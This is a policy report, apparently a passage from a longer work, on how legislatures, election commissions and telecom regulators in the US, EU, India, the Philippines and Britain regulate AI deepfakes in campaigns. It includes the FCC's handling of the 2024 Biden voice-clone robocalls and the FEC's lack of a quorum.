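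Who may enforce a law probably affects how often it is enforced. In most states a candidate shown in a deepfake can sue whoever paid for it, but in Maryland only the state can enforce the law, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026).

### The Minnesota advertisement

A dispute in Minnesota in June 2026 shows how much can depend on a statute's wording. North Star Dawn, a political committee, ran an attack advertisement against Lieutenant Governor Peggy Flanagan, who was seeking the Democratic nomination for the US Senate. The advertisement used a manipulated photograph of her holding out a hand in front of a pile of money. Flanagan called it a deepfake, and the committee called the allegation baseless.

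Minnesota's deepfake ban covers only content so realistic that a reasonable person would believe the conduct happened, according to CBS News' *Peggy Flanagan slams ad for using "AI deepfake"*. The maker must also have lacked the person's consent and meant to injure a candidate or influence an election. Political analyst Blois Olson thought the image in the ad Flanagan criticized was closer to the caricatures that campaigns have used for decades (Selvig, 2026, *Flanagan criticizes attack ad which claims include an AI deepfake*).

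Timing may also have put the advertisement outside the ban. Selvig reported that the ban applies within 90 days of an election, which would cover the advertisement because the primary was 68 days away. But CBS News describes two periods, one covering the 90 days before a party's nominating convention and the other starting when absentee voting opens, which in Minnesota is 46 days before a primary. The party had already endorsed Flanagan, so on that account the advertisement ran between the two periods and the ban did not apply, however realistic the picture was. A text message that FOX 9 covered in April in *AI campaign text sparks deepfake law questions in Minnesota* (2026) was inside the pre-convention period, because the Republican convention was a month away.

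FOX 9's *New era of AI in political ads raises concerns over deepfakes* reported that Flanagan's campaign said it was considering legal options and that the law had not yet been tested in court. Law360's *Minn. AG Says X Lacks Standing To Challenge Deepfake Law* reported that when the social media company X challenged the law, the state's attorney general asked the judge to dismiss the case, arguing that X had not shown a credible threat of prosecution.

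Critics think these laws target the wrong problem. Powers Gardner and Cleland (2026), in *Protect Elections by Punishing Deception Narrowly, Not by Banning Technology*, argue that a narrow definition of AI lets liars switch to another tool, while a broad one covers ordinary photo editing. They add that election officials now worry more about fake evidence of fraud than about fake advertisements. During the June primary in Los Angeles County, people used AI to alter public footage of ballot counting, which a law that protects only candidates' likenesses would not cover.

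### Congress

Dickerson's advice to go to Congress has not yet produced a law. When the FEC deadlocked in 2023, Representative Yvette Clarke had already introduced a bill to extend the disclosure rules for television and radio ads to online ads and to require a notice on ads that used AI. Three Democratic senators had a similar bill. In May 2024 the Senate Rules Committee approved two bills, one to ban deceptive AI media about federal candidates and one to require labels. Mitch McConnell, then the Republican leader, opposed them, arguing that the bills would give politicians another tool against speech they disliked. A Republican senator blocked an attempt to pass them by unanimous consent that July, and the full Senate never voted on them.

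The disagreement was about speech as much as AI, and a Senate minority can block most bills. By August 2026 there was still no federal standard, and House Democrats said they would push a bill in 2027 if they won control of the chamber. State laws do not make up for its absence. Louisiana's statute excludes candidates for federal office, so a forged video of a congressional candidate there does not have to carry a warning.

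Congress has come closer to undoing the states' laws than to passing one of its own. A provision in the 2025 budget bill would have barred states from regulating AI models for ten years, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1, according to Ballotpedia's *State of Deepfake Legislation 2025 Annual Report* (2025). Public Citizen saw the provision as a threat to election deepfake laws. A proposed amendment, later withdrawn, would have exempted generally applicable laws. Under that exemption, a ban on deceiving voters by any means might have survived, but a statute written specifically for AI would have been at much greater risk.

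In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and asked for a draft bill to override them. The order listed subjects the bill should leave to the states, including child safety but not elections. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, however, and the 29 state deepfake laws were still in effect in August 2026.

### The European Union

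The European Parliament and the member governments adopted the EU's regulation on political advertising in 2024, and it has applied in full since October 2025. Political advertisements must carry a label identifying who paid for them, and anyone who uses personal data to target them needs explicit consent from the person whose data is used. The advertiser must also disclose whether an AI system chose who would see the advertisement.

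Google and Meta responded to the regulation by withdrawing from political advertising in the EU. Google announced its decision in November 2024 and Meta in July 2025, both citing legal uncertainty. The legislature could bind the platforms but could not make them sell advertisements. Campaigns can still post synthetic content for free, and the regulation's duties on paid advertising mostly do not apply to those posts. Losing paid advertising probably hurts new parties more than established ones, whose leaders voters already know.

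The EU's AI Act lists as high-risk any AI system intended to influence the outcome of an election or how people vote, but not tools that only help to organise a campaign. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, keep records and allow for human oversight. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026), so they will not apply to any European election before then.

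The word "intended" also limits the category. A bot that a party builds to win over undecided voters would fall within it, but a general chatbot that happens to favour one candidate probably would not, because its provider did not intend it to influence voters. The South Korean and Singaporean bans and state laws on campaign deepfakes do not cover that chatbot either. *AI and Elections* (Marques, 2026) compares these systems with Brazil's court-written rules, which it counts among the most comprehensive in force.

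### Incumbents as authors

The main objection is that legislators are writing rules for contests in which they are candidates. McConnell made a version of this argument in the Senate, and R Street Institute's *Update on 2025 State Legislation to Regulate Election Deepfakes* raises the concern that fines, injunctions and prosecutions widen the government's role in policing political speech. The same objection applies to enforcement. In April 2026, South Korea's prime minister, whose party was contesting the June elections, announced strict enforcement and maximum penalties for deepfakes (OECD, *South Korean Government Cracks Down on AI-Generated Deepfake Election Content*, 2026).

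Defenders reply that parties which may soon be out of power want fair rules, for the reasons given in the model of two alternating parties. Consistent with this, Public Citizen found support from both parties in every state that had passed a deepfake law. In South Korea the opposition held the Assembly and the president could veto its bills, so neither side could have imposed a rule alone. The laws have also caused trouble for people in office. A Republican legislature passed Texas's ban, and the 2026 complaint under it was against a Republican lieutenant governor.

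But the reply covers only bias between the parties. Two parties that take turns in power will each refuse a rule that favours the other, yet their sitting members may agree on one that disadvantages outsiders. Votes from both parties are therefore to be expected whether a law is fair or protects incumbents. The content of the laws is a better test, and the evidence there is mixed. Most states exempt satire, which helps challengers with little money, and most let a candidate sue without waiting for a prosecutor. However, the first person Oregon investigated over videos attacking an opponent was an outsider mocking a governor and a member of Congress.

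The reply is weakest in Singapore, where the same party has governed since 1959 and has had little reason to fear rules written by its rivals. The opposition has to rely on the wording of the act, which covers fakes that flatter ministers as well as those that mock them, and on a Returning Officer whose department is part of the Prime Minister's Office.

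## The case for electoral commissions

In Singapore, an official in the Prime Minister's Office makes the final decision on a deepfake. Elsewhere, the usual way to keep ministers out of such decisions is an independent commission, whose members do not sit in the legislature or take orders from the cabinet.

One argument for commissions is their staff's long experience of campaigns. Staff read the accounts, answer candidates' questions and handle complaints from rivals, so they often knew a deceptive tactic before AI made it easier. In 2000 a Republican congressional campaign in California sent voters a letter attacking its Democratic opponent under the letterhead of the Orange County Democrats. Only a line in very small print on the back flap of the envelope identified the real sender. The Federal Election Commission found reason to believe that the campaign had broken the law against posing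 as another candidate or party. Sean Cooksey, the Republican who chaired the commission in 2024, recalls the case in his *Concurring Statement of Chairman Sean J. Cooksey*. A cloned voice on the phone misleads voters in much the same way as that letterhead did.

Commissions also already deal with every party, and they work between elections. A parliament dissolves before a general election and a court waits for a lawsuit, but a commission can write to all the parties on any working day. If it has rule-making power, it can revise a rule after each election without a new statute, which is an agency's main advantage in the delegation model.

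### India's three advisories

The Election Commission of India issued its first instructions on deepfakes on 6 May 2024, the day before the third of seven rounds of voting in that year's general election. It told parties to take down deepfakes and other false material within three hours of noticing it, warn the member responsible, and report unlawful posts and fake accounts to the platforms. On 16 January 2025, about three weeks before Delhi elected its assembly, the commission asked parties to label AI-made campaign material with terms such as "AI-Generated" or "Synthetic Content".

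The third advisory, on 24 October 2025, came 13 days before voting began in the state of Bihar and was far more specific. The label must fill at least a tenth of the visible picture, or run through the first tenth of an audio clip. The material must also name whoever is responsible for it. Parties may not use a person's face or voice without consent in a way likely to mislead voters, and they must remove any such material from their official accounts within three hours of notice. Each party must keep internal records of the AI material it produces, including who created it and when, so that the commission can check them.

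The commission thus revised its approach twice in under eighteen months, and few legislatures could amend a statute that often. Each revision filled a gap that the last campaign had exposed. The 2024 version did not mention labels, and the January 2025 version did not mention their size.

The advisories have a weaker legal basis than their detail suggests. The commission relies on Article 324 of the constitution, which gives it the superintendence, direction and control of elections. In 1978 India's Supreme Court held that the article lets the commission act where the law is silent, and in 1984 it added that the commission cannot use the article to override a statute. The advisories seem to fit within those limits, since Parliament has passed no law on AI in campaigns. They cover parties, candidates and their campaigners, but not platforms or supporters who make fakes and post them from private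 accounts.

The advisories set no penalties, but the commission has other sanctions. It enforces the Model Code of Conduct, a set of campaign rules that the parties have accepted but that are not set in statute. It can rebuke politicians who break the code or bar them from campaigning for a few days. Under a 1968 order on party symbols, it can also suspend or withdraw a party's recognition for defying its lawful directions. Losing recognition would hurt a party because many voters find it on the ballot by its symbol. Whether an advisory counts as a lawful direction is unsettled.

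There is little sign that the commission has punished a party for ignoring its instructions on AI, and the enforceable orders have come from a court and a ministry. In the best-known dispute, in September 2025, the Bihar branch of the opposition Congress party posted a video in which an AI-generated imitation of Prime Minister Narendra Modi's late mother scolds him in a dream. The party had arguably followed the commission's instructions, since it marked the video as AI-generated. Modi's party complained, and the Patna High Court ordered the video's removal. In February 2026 the central government placed a labelling duty on the platforms themselves through its information technology rules.

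### The Philippine resolution

In September 2024, eight months before the country's midterm elections, the Philippines' Commission on Elections adopted Resolution No. 11064 on social media and AI in campaigning. The resolution required candidates and parties to register their campaign accounts and websites with the commission and disclose any use of AI in their campaign material. It also prohibited using deepfakes and fake accounts to spread disinformation about the election.

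Breaking the Philippine election commission's AI rules is an election offence, which the country's election code punishes with one to six years in prison and a ban from public office. Legislators had already written the offence and the penalty, so the commission only had to describe the new conduct they covered. A Filipino candidate who leaves off a label therefore risks prosecution, while an Indian party that does the same risks the disapproval of India's election commission.

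The Philippine electoral commission has firmer power over candidates than over ordinary citizens. In 2015 the country's Supreme Court ruled that the commission could not make a Catholic diocese take down an oversized banner telling the faithful which candidates to reject, because the diocese was neither a candidate nor a party. A voter who shares a deepfake of a senator could raise the same defence.

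### How the FEC came to write no rule

Public Citizen asked the FEC to say that an existing statute against impersonation covered deepfakes. Its first petition failed on a tied vote in June 2023. The group filed a second on 13 July, and in August the commissioners voted unanimously to invite comments on it. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Campaign Finance Policy* (2024) notes that at least some of them still had reservations about the commission's authority or about using the impersonation clause for this purpose. The commission received more than 2,000 comments, including one from 52 members of Congress who wanted it to act.

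Public Citizen asked for a narrow rule under which candidates and their agents would face the existing penalties for misrepresenting a rival through deliberately false AI content, unless the content carried a clear notice that AI had made it and that the events were not real. Public Citizen conceded that the rule would not apply to outside groups, such as the political committee that attacked Peggy Flanagan in Minnesota, because this part of the statute covers only candidates and people acting for them.

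The decision took another year. In August 2024 Cooksey told Axios that the commission would make no new rules on AI in political advertising that year. He had also objected that summer to the FCC's planned rule, which he saw as an intrusion on the FEC's territory. On 19 September the commissioners approved two documents by five votes to one, according to *FEC Issues No New Rulemaking in the use of AI*, from the AAPC, the trade association of political consultants. In the FEC's *Artificial Intelligence in Campaign Ads* (2024), they declined to start a rulemaking and committed to applying existing law to new technologies case by case.

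The companion document, the FEC's *Fraudulent Misrepresentation of Campaign Authority* (2024), is an interpretive rule. It describes the statute as "technology neutral", meaning a campaign can commit the fraud with AI, forged signatures or any other means. It also states that the rule does not bind the commission or the public and creates no rights or duties.

Hardly anyone had disputed that forgery using AI is still forgery, but it was unclear whether a fake showing a rival doing something they never did counts as misrepresentation. During the Republican primary, Ron DeSantis's campaign shared AI-generated images of Donald Trump hugging Anthony Fauci, a former head of the US infectious disease institute. The Republican National Committee argued that such images broke no law as long as the DeSantis campaign did not pose as Trump's. The Regulatory Review's *Artificial Intelligence in Political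 Campaigns* notes that the commission left the point undecided.

Cooksey answered that, by his reading, past cases let a campaign distort or even invent an opponent's words as long as a proper disclaimer identifies who is behind the message. On that view, the California letter broke the law because of its letterhead, regardless of what it alleged about the opponent.

Ellen Weintraub, the Democratic vice chair, thought the commission could have done more within its limits. A rule could have set criteria for identifying a misrepresentation, settled whether a disclaimer cures one, and decided whether the deception must be deliberate. Had the commission moved faster, it could have finished before the November 2024 election. Weintraub has the stronger argument, because the commission had decades of decisions to draw on, many of them cited in Cooksey's own statement. But no rule under the existing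 statute could have reached outside groups, and two of the Democrats who voted for the guidance acknowledged its limits. Lindenbaum and Broussard (2024), in *Statement of Commissioners Dara Lindenbaum and Shana M. Broussard on Interpretive Rule*, called it a small piece of the puzzle and hoped Congress would pass something more comprehensive.

### Nineteen months without a quorum

Deciding case by case requires a quorum, which the FEC kept for only seven more months. In February 2025 President Trump fired Weintraub. *As of Today, the FEC Can’t Enforce Campaign Finance Laws* (Brennan Center, 2025) calls the firing unprecedented, and Weintraub calls it illegal. Cooksey had already resigned. Allen Dickerson left when his term ended on 30 April, reducing the commission to three members, and it has had no quorum since 1 May 2025. In October Trey Trainor, the last Republican, resigned to run for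 Congress in Texas, leaving only Lindenbaum and Shana Broussard, both Democrats.

The FEC's staff kept reviewing financial reports, receiving complaints and recommending which ones to pursue, according to Broussard (2026), in *Statement of Chair Shana M. Broussard on the One-Year Anniversary*, so Public Citizen overstated when it described the agency as closed. But when Senate Majority PAC, a Democratic group, sued over the commission's delay in handling a complaint, the commission could not defend itself in court. The FEC's *Notice of Lack of Quorum* (2026), filed by government lawyers, explained that authorising a defence takes four votes.

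Stalled enforcement matters rose from 154 to 307 in a year, according to figures that Public Citizen's *FEC Shutdown Nears One-Year Mark With No Quorum, No Consequences* (2026) attributes to Broussard. NOTUS reported a lower number from her, at least 195 in early March 2026, so the two counts may measure different things. Greenwood reported that by December nearly a third of the backlog was approaching the five-year limit for seeking civil penalties. Some campaigns will therefore escape a fine because of when they broke the law.

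The gap lasted through nearly all of the midterm campaign. In July 2026, Representatives Mike Lawler, a Republican, and Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, made a request to the FEC about AI chatbots, according to CBS News' *Weeks before Election Day, the nation's campaign finance regulator can't enforce* (2026). The commission had only two members left, so it could not have opened a rulemaking even if both had wanted one.

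Some former officials think the lack of a quorum does less damage than it appears to. Brad Smith, a Republican who once chaired the commission, told NOTUS that no decent lawyer would advise a client to break the law because the commission lacked a quorum. Complainants can also sue an alleged offender directly when the commission fails to act, but a lawsuit takes time and money and cannot produce a general rule.

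The Senate planned to vote on the evening of 7 December 2026 on more than 100 of Trump's nominees, including two Republicans for the FEC, Ashley Stow and Andrew Woodson. Greenwood (2026), in *FEC on the Cusp of Regaining Quorum as Senate Prepares to Vote*, expected the Senate to confirm them. They would bring the commission to exactly four members, any one of whom could block a rule on AI. A single resignation would again leave the commission unable to make decisions, and from January a Democratic majority in the Senate could refuse to confirm a replacement.

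### Britain's three-hour warning

Britain's Electoral Commission has begun using AI to find deepfakes. During the local elections of May 2026, it ran about three million social media posts through an AI system, which flagged 147. Staff reviewed each of these and judged ten to be seriously misleading, and the commission referred those to the social media companies or the police. Vijay Rangarajan, the commission's chief executive, gave these figures and said the posts had not had much effect (Ball, 2026, *UK Election Watchdog Develops AI System to Flag Deepfakes Within 3 Hours*).

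The software flagged roughly one post in 20,000, and staff dismissed about fourteen of every fifteen flagged posts. Human reviewers could manage that workload even at several times the volume. The figures do not include the misleading posts the software missed. Estimating that number would require checking a sample of the posts it did not flag, and for rare content that sample would have to be very large.

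The commission wants to turn the pilot into a warning service. When staff confirm that a post meets the threshold, they would tell the candidate or party within three hours of its first appearance, because Rangarajan thinks a post takes about that long to go viral. He calls the approach "perpetrator neutral", meaning that it does not depend on finding out who made a fake. Tracing the maker takes weeks or months, if it works at all, and the election is over by then.

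His example was a deepfake from Ireland's 2025 presidential election, which showed the candidate Catherine Connolly announcing that she had withdrawn and that the vote was cancelled. Connolly went on to win. A candidate who hears of such a video within three hours can record a denial the same day, and broadcasters can carry it.

The commission cannot make a platform remove the video, however. It can only refer the post, and it has asked for a power to order removals. The UK government's *Representation of the People Bill 2026* (2026) describes a plan to raise the commission's maximum fine from £20,000 to £500,000 per offence, because larger parties can treat the present sum as a cost of doing business. The commission would also take over offences by candidates and local campaigners that now go to the police, and it could share information with other regulators. Digital campaigning appears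 only as a subject on which agencies might exchange information, and the measures include no deepfake offence or removal orders.

Ministers have gone no further since. On 1 December 2026, Mortimer (2026) reported in *Ministers Reject Ban on AI Deepfakes of Politicians* that they had refused a ban because, they said, nobody has a reliable way to tell what AI has made. This is a good objection to a rule that depends on proving the use of AI, but a weaker one to a rule on deception. According to Rangarajan, the commission's staff sorted the 147 posts by how misleading they were. Somebody who knows that Connolly is still a candidate can call that video false without knowing which software made it.

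### Expertise and power

Britain's electoral commission can find a deepfake but cannot remove it. The Philippine commission can threaten a candidate with prison, but the threat's effect depends on the commission's ability to find the offender. India's commission can measure the label on a video that a party admits to making, but if the party does not admit to making it, the commission depends on records kept by the people it is checking.

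Legislators can fairly quickly give a commission the power it lacks. One clause in a statute would let the British commission order removals, and one Senate vote can restore the FEC's quorum and so its ability to act. But expertise takes years to build and is lost when staff leave. The FEC had 250 employees in January 2026, its lowest number since 1990, although the number of transactions campaigns report to it had grown from 45 million in 2012 to 503 million in 2024. The agency estimated in its financial report that it had lost about 229 years of institutional knowledge through departures in the 2026 fiscal year.

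Cooksey argued that the FEC never had the relevant expertise. Trainor agreed, asking in the Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence is free speech, let’s treat it that way* (2024) how much AI in an advertisement is too much and whether it matters what data trained the model. The FEC is badly placed to answer either question, but it would need the answers only for a rule about AI as such. The commission has been deciding for decades whether messages trick voters about who is speaking.

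Rangarajan also doubted that his commission was the right place for large-scale monitoring of social media, and thought others could do it better as long as the commission could use the results. That would mean a body with technical staff searching for suspicious posts, and the commission judging which could mislead voters about the election. The commission would still need a legal power, its own or another body's, to enforce its judgments.

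### The risk to neutrality

An electoral commission that runs the vote needs the losers to accept the result. If it took down one side's videos during the campaign and that side loses, the losers can cite the removals as a reason to reject the result. On this argument, commissions should not regulate what campaigns say, however well they understand it.

The danger varies with the commission's other duties. The Indian and Philippine commissions administer the vote itself, so a dispute over a deepfake can become a dispute over the count. The FEC has the least to lose because it does not count votes, although its Republican members have pressed the objection hardest, on free speech grounds. One commenter on the 2023 petition, the Institute for Free Speech, argued that a regulator could not decide whether the picture of Trump and Fauci was meant to do damage without a lot of context. Supplying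 that context draws a commission into the argument between the candidates.

Rangarajan responds by narrowing the commission's role. He told a meeting at the Conservative Party's conference in October 2026 that its concern is with statements that could undermine the running of the election, such as a false announcement that a candidate has withdrawn, and that it should not arbitrate between candidates' rival claims. A commission knows the truth about the running of the election better than anyone, and no party can respectably defend lies about it. But this limit would exclude a forged recording of a candidate taking a bribe, which might change more votes.

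India's commission relies on rules about form, such as requiring a label to cover a tenth of the screen. Anyone can check whether a video complies, whichever party made it. But the October 2025 advisory also bans misleading uses of a person's face or voice, and enforcing that ban requires judgement. In 2025 the opposition leader Rahul Gandhi accused the commission of colluding with the governing party to steal votes. The commission denied this, but voters who believe Gandhi will not regard it as a fair judge of his party's videos.

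Lindenbaum and Broussard rely on agreement between the parties. They wrote that AI attacks hit both sides and that Democrats and Republicans on the commission had worked out the guidance together. But in 2024 that agreement covered only nonbinding guidance.

Issuing warnings instead of removal orders lowers the stakes but doesn't remove the problem, because staff still choose which candidates get a call. The British commission could address suspicion by publishing every warning after the election, with the post that prompted it, so that the parties could compare their treatment. A commission can easily stray, as Rangarajan showed at the same meeting when he said that the commission thought it had detected signs of a platform's algorithm favouring one political viewpoint during an election, but did not name the network. British law gives the commission no remedy for such bias, and without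 a name or published evidence neither the company nor the parties can test the charge.

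## The case for telecom and broadcasting regulators

Rangarajan would leave the monitoring of social media to a technical body, and most countries already have one for phone calls and broadcasts. A telecom regulator employs engineers and investigators. It licenses or registers the companies that carry messages, so it can demand their records and fine them. A phone company or television station is easier to find than someone who clones a candidate's voice, and it has reason to comply because it wants to stay in business.

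The best evidence for this view comes from the FCC, the American regulator, and its response to a single evening of phone calls.

### The New Hampshire calls

On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, Democratic voters began getting calls from a voice that sounded like President Biden's. It told them to "save your vote for the November election", as if they could not vote in both elections. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had written the script and paid a New Orleans magician $150 to clone the voice with software from ElevenLabs.

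Fortune (2024) reported that the calls displayed the personal mobile number of Kathy Sullivan, a former chair of the state's Democratic Party who was helping to run a write-in campaign for Biden. According to the FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2024), Kramer had found the number in filings on the Federal Election Commission's website. The recording told people to call that number to stop further calls, so Sullivan's phone kept ringing through dinner. By 7:12 that evening, Kramer's contractor had placed 9,581 calls in about an hour.

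Each company that carries a phone call has a record of which company passed it the call, so the calls could be traced even though Kramer had assured the magician that the false number made this impossible. The Industry Traceback Group, a consortium that the FCC has registered for this work, follows those records backwards. Its answer to an FCC subpoena, dated 31 January, identified Lingo Telecom as the carrier that first put many of the calls on the public network. Lingo named its customer, Life Corporation. Life's answer, dated 7 February, led investigators to a sister company called Voice Broadcasting and to its client, Kramer. This was about two weeks before the magician went to the press on 23 February.

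On 6 February the FCC ordered Lingo to stop carrying illegal robocalls and told all other American carriers that they could refuse Lingo's traffic if it did not fix the problem within 48 hours. Being cut off by other carriers is probably worse for a phone company than a fine.

All of this came too late for the primary, which had ended eight days before the traceback group answered. Tracing calls also depends on the phone network's records, so investigators would have much more trouble following a video through the closed chat groups that worried South Korean officials.

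### A 1991 law and a synthetic voice

With some exceptions, the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 bans the use of "an artificial or prerecorded voice" in calls to homes without the recipient's consent. In *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls* (2024), the FCC ruled unanimously that AI-generated voices are artificial because no person is speaking. It adopted the ruling 12 days after the New Hampshire calls, and the ruling took effect six days later, on 8 February.

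The FCC had already opened an inquiry into AI and robocalls the previous November, and 26 state attorneys general had asked for this reading in January. No commenter opposed it.

*FCC Extends Regulatory Reach Over AI* (2024), from the law firm Wiley Rein, explains that callers may still use AI voices if they follow the restrictions on other artificial voices. Press reports that the FCC had made AI robocalls illegal therefore went too far. The restrictions are looser for campaigns than for salespeople. The U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Order* (2025), in a lawsuit over the Biden calls, notes FCC guidance that campaigns may make prerecorded calls to landlines without consent, though they must still offer a working way to opt out. A campaign that identifies itself and provides an opt-out may therefore use a cloned voice in calls to landlines across a state.

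The ruling also mattered less to the Biden calls than its timing suggests. Kramer's message was a recording, so the 1991 law would have covered it as a "prerecorded voice" even without the ruling. The ruling matters more for bots that generate their replies during the call, since nothing in such a call is prerecorded. It does little about campaign bots that hold conversations by text message, because they don't use a voice.

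In August 2024 the FCC proposed going further with *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers From Unwanted Robocalls* (2024), a rule that would have made callers disclose an AI-generated voice at the start of a call. The commission was still working on it when Donald Trump won the presidency in November.

### The fines and the trial

The FCC fined Kramer $6 million in September 2024 under a different statute, the Truth in Caller ID Act of 2009, which bars anyone from sending false caller information to defraud, cause harm or wrongfully obtain something of value. Staff verified 3,000 of the calls, and the commission charged $1,000 for each, then doubled the total because the conduct was deliberate and harmful. Nathan Simington, a Republican commissioner, dissented. Ledbetter (2025) reported in *FCC Proposes Almost $4.5 Million Fine for Illegal Robocall Scheme*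 that Simington was still voting against the agency's fines the following February, when a Supreme Court decision on jury trials had put them in doubt. The Court's 2026 ruling on the FCC's penalty orders removed most of that doubt.

The FCC pursued Lingo because the company had vouched for the calls. American carriers attach a digital signature to a call, which shows how sure they are that the caller may use the displayed number, and Lingo gave Kramer's calls the highest rating without checking. Lingo told Fortune that it had no part in producing the calls and had followed the rules. The agency first sought $2 million, and in August 2024 the company agreed to pay $1 million, WBUR (2024) reported. Lingo also agreed to check its customers and their numbers more strictly. That promise may protect more voters than the fine on Kramer, because Lingo carries many other people's calls.

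Kramer has said he will not pay. The FCC cannot collect the money by itself and has to refer the case to the Justice Department, which can sue. It won a judgment of nearly $10 million against Scott Rhodes, for example, whom the FCC had fined for thousands of malicious calls from false numbers, but a judgment does not guarantee payment.

New Hampshire prosecuted Kramer under its election laws and lost. *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden* (Ramer, 2025) reports that Kramer admitted organising the calls and said he meant them as a warning about AI. The defence argued that the law against voter suppression did not apply because the primary was a meaningless straw poll that the Democratic National Committee had not sanctioned. It also argued that Kramer had not impersonated a candidate, since the message never gave Biden's name and Biden had not declared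 himself a candidate in that primary. In June 2025 the jury acquitted Kramer of all 11 felony charges and all 11 misdemeanours.

Three voters and the League of Women Voters, a civic group, did better in a civil suit, where they only had to show that their claims were more likely true than not. In the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Report and Recommendation* (2025), a magistrate judge found Kramer liable under the 1991 phone law, the Voting Rights Act and two state laws. The judge treated the FCC's findings as persuasive evidence that Kramer had acted knowingly, which allowed the court to triple the damages to $7,500 per voter. The Center Square reported that the district judge accepted the recommendation. According to the League, the judgment bars Kramer from running such a campaign in any US election.

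The phone laws worked where the state's election laws failed because they regulate the call. The FCC needed to show a false number and an intent to defraud or harm, so it didn't matter whether the primary counted or whether Biden was a candidate in it. The caller ID law also applies to "any person", whereas the clause that Public Citizen asked the FEC to use covers only candidates and people acting for them. The FEC would have struggled to apply that clause to Kramer. He had worked for Dean Phillips, who was running against Biden, but on ballot access in other states, and he said the Phillips campaign knew nothing about the calls.

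Kramer, however, gave the FCC no substantive response and never appeared in the civil case, which made enforcement easier and left the phone laws untested against a determined defence.

### Labels on broadcast advertisements

The FCC had no such statute to support its next attempt. In July 2024 the commissioners proposed that radio and television stations announce on air when a political advertisement contained AI-generated content. The vote was three to two along party lines, according to CommLawCenter's *FCC Attempts to Regulate Artificial Intelligence in Political Advertising*. Stations would also have had to ask each buyer of political airtime about AI-generated content and record the answer in their public files. Cable and satellite operators would have had similar duties for programming they originate.

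The text in the Federal Register (2024) covers advertisements about issues as well as candidates, at every level of government. It would not have banned anything, but it defines AI-generated content as any image, audio or video that "computational technology" has generated to depict a person, event or situation. That definition is so broad that a computer-animated map of a flood might need the announcement. Voters who heard the announcement that often would learn little about which advertisements were deceptive.

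The proposal was also limited by the FCC's authority. It did not apply to digital and streaming platforms, according to Holtzman Vogel's *FCC Regulation of AI-Generated Political Ads Could Go into Effect This Cycle* (2024). A campaign could have run the same video with an announcement on the evening news and without one on YouTube, and some viewers would have taken the missing announcement as a sign that the online version was real.

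Brendan Carr, a Republican commissioner, had already called the idea "as misguided as it is unlawful", according to *FCC Chair Proposes AI Disclosure Requirements for Political Ads*. Carr (2024), in *Statement of Commissioner Brendan Carr, Dissenting*, linked it to the Democratic National Committee and objected to new controls on political speech "at the eleventh hour". He had a point about the timing, since the comment period ended on 19 September, less than seven weeks before the election. The FCC adopted no rule before the vote, and the proposal stalled after Trump made Carr chairman in January 2025, which gave him control over what the commission votes on.

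The agency's position on AI disclosure then changed with its leadership, as one would expect from Stephenson's comparison of agencies and courts. In his December 2025 order on state AI laws, Trump told the FCC's chairman to begin considering a federal disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws.

### The quarrel with the FEC

The FCC argued that its rule would fill gaps left by the FEC. In a statement quoted by Radio World, it pointed out that the FEC "does not oversee television and radio stations". It argued that the FEC's authority covers federal candidates but not independent issue campaigns or state and local races. The FEC could handle online advertisements for federal candidates while the FCC handled television and radio. The FCC also presented the rule as a continuation of stations' existing duties, since they have kept public files on political advertising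 for more than 80 years and must announce who paid for what they broadcast.

Cooksey, then the FEC's chairman, replied that the plan would "sow chaos" and "invade the FEC's jurisdiction". Congress gave the FEC exclusive civil enforcement power over federal campaign finance law, which already requires notices in candidates' advertisements. The FCC would be adding its own notice to the same thirty-second advertisements in the middle of a campaign. Weintraub, the FEC's Democratic vice chair, supported the FCC's plan.

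Cooksey's objection is weak as a general principle, because both agencies have long required notices on political broadcasts. It is stronger against this notice, because the existing announcements tell viewers who paid for an advertisement, while the FCC wanted a statement about how it was made. FIRE, a free speech group, argued that the FCC had no power to require such a statement.

The FCC relied partly on broadcasters' duty to take reasonable steps to keep false or deceptive material off the air. But the Communications Act forbids stations from censoring candidates' advertisements, so a station generally has to run a candidate's deepfake even if it knows the video is fake. That makes the duty a weak basis for regulating candidates' advertisements.

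### What judges now owe the regulator

The FCC adopted its advertising proposal twelve days after the Supreme Court made it harder for agencies to defend rules that rest on doubtful authority. Since a 1984 decision called *Chevron*, American judges had accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute even if they would have read it differently. The Court ended that practice on 28 June 2024 in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Judges must now find the best reading themselves, though they may still learn from the agency's reasoning, and Congress can still expressly give an agency discretion. In January 2025 a federal appeals court relied on *Loper Bright* to strike down the FCC's net neutrality rules, which had barred internet providers from favouring some traffic over other traffic.

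The ruling on AI voices faces a related problem because it only interprets the 1991 law. A separate statute gives opponents of an FCC order 60 days to challenge it in an appeals court, and many trial courts used to treat the FCC's interpretation as binding after that. In June 2025, the Supreme Court held 6–3 in *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson*, a case about unwanted faxes, that the FCC's interpretation does not bind trial courts in enforcement suits. A judge hearing a case about a cloned voice may therefore decide independently whether the voice is "artificial" under the 1991 law.

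Most judges would probably agree with the FCC that an AI-generated voice is "artificial". The word is an ordinary one, and in 2023 a federal appeals court described an artificial voice as including one "originated by artificial intelligence". But that remark was an aside in a case about text messages, which the court held do not use a voice.

The FCC's interpretations of who is responsible for a call are more open to challenge. The 1991 law penalizes whoever "initiates" a call but does not define the word. In 2013 and 2015 the FCC ruled that liability extends to companies that are deeply involved in placing a call, or for whom the caller acts as an agent. The New Hampshire court relied on those rulings in March 2025 when it refused to dismiss the claims against Voice Broadcasting and Life. Both companies had settled by the time *McLaughlin* was decided three months later. Another judge could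 now read "initiates" more narrowly and find such companies not liable, which would weaken one of the main advantages of regulating the channel. District judges had already begun to disagree in 2025 about whether a text message is a "call" under another part of the same law.

None of this affects Kramer's $6 million fine, which rests on the wording of the 2009 Act. Congress could protect the ruling on AI voices by writing it into the statute or expressly authorising the FCC to define an artificial voice.

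### Platforms in the European Union

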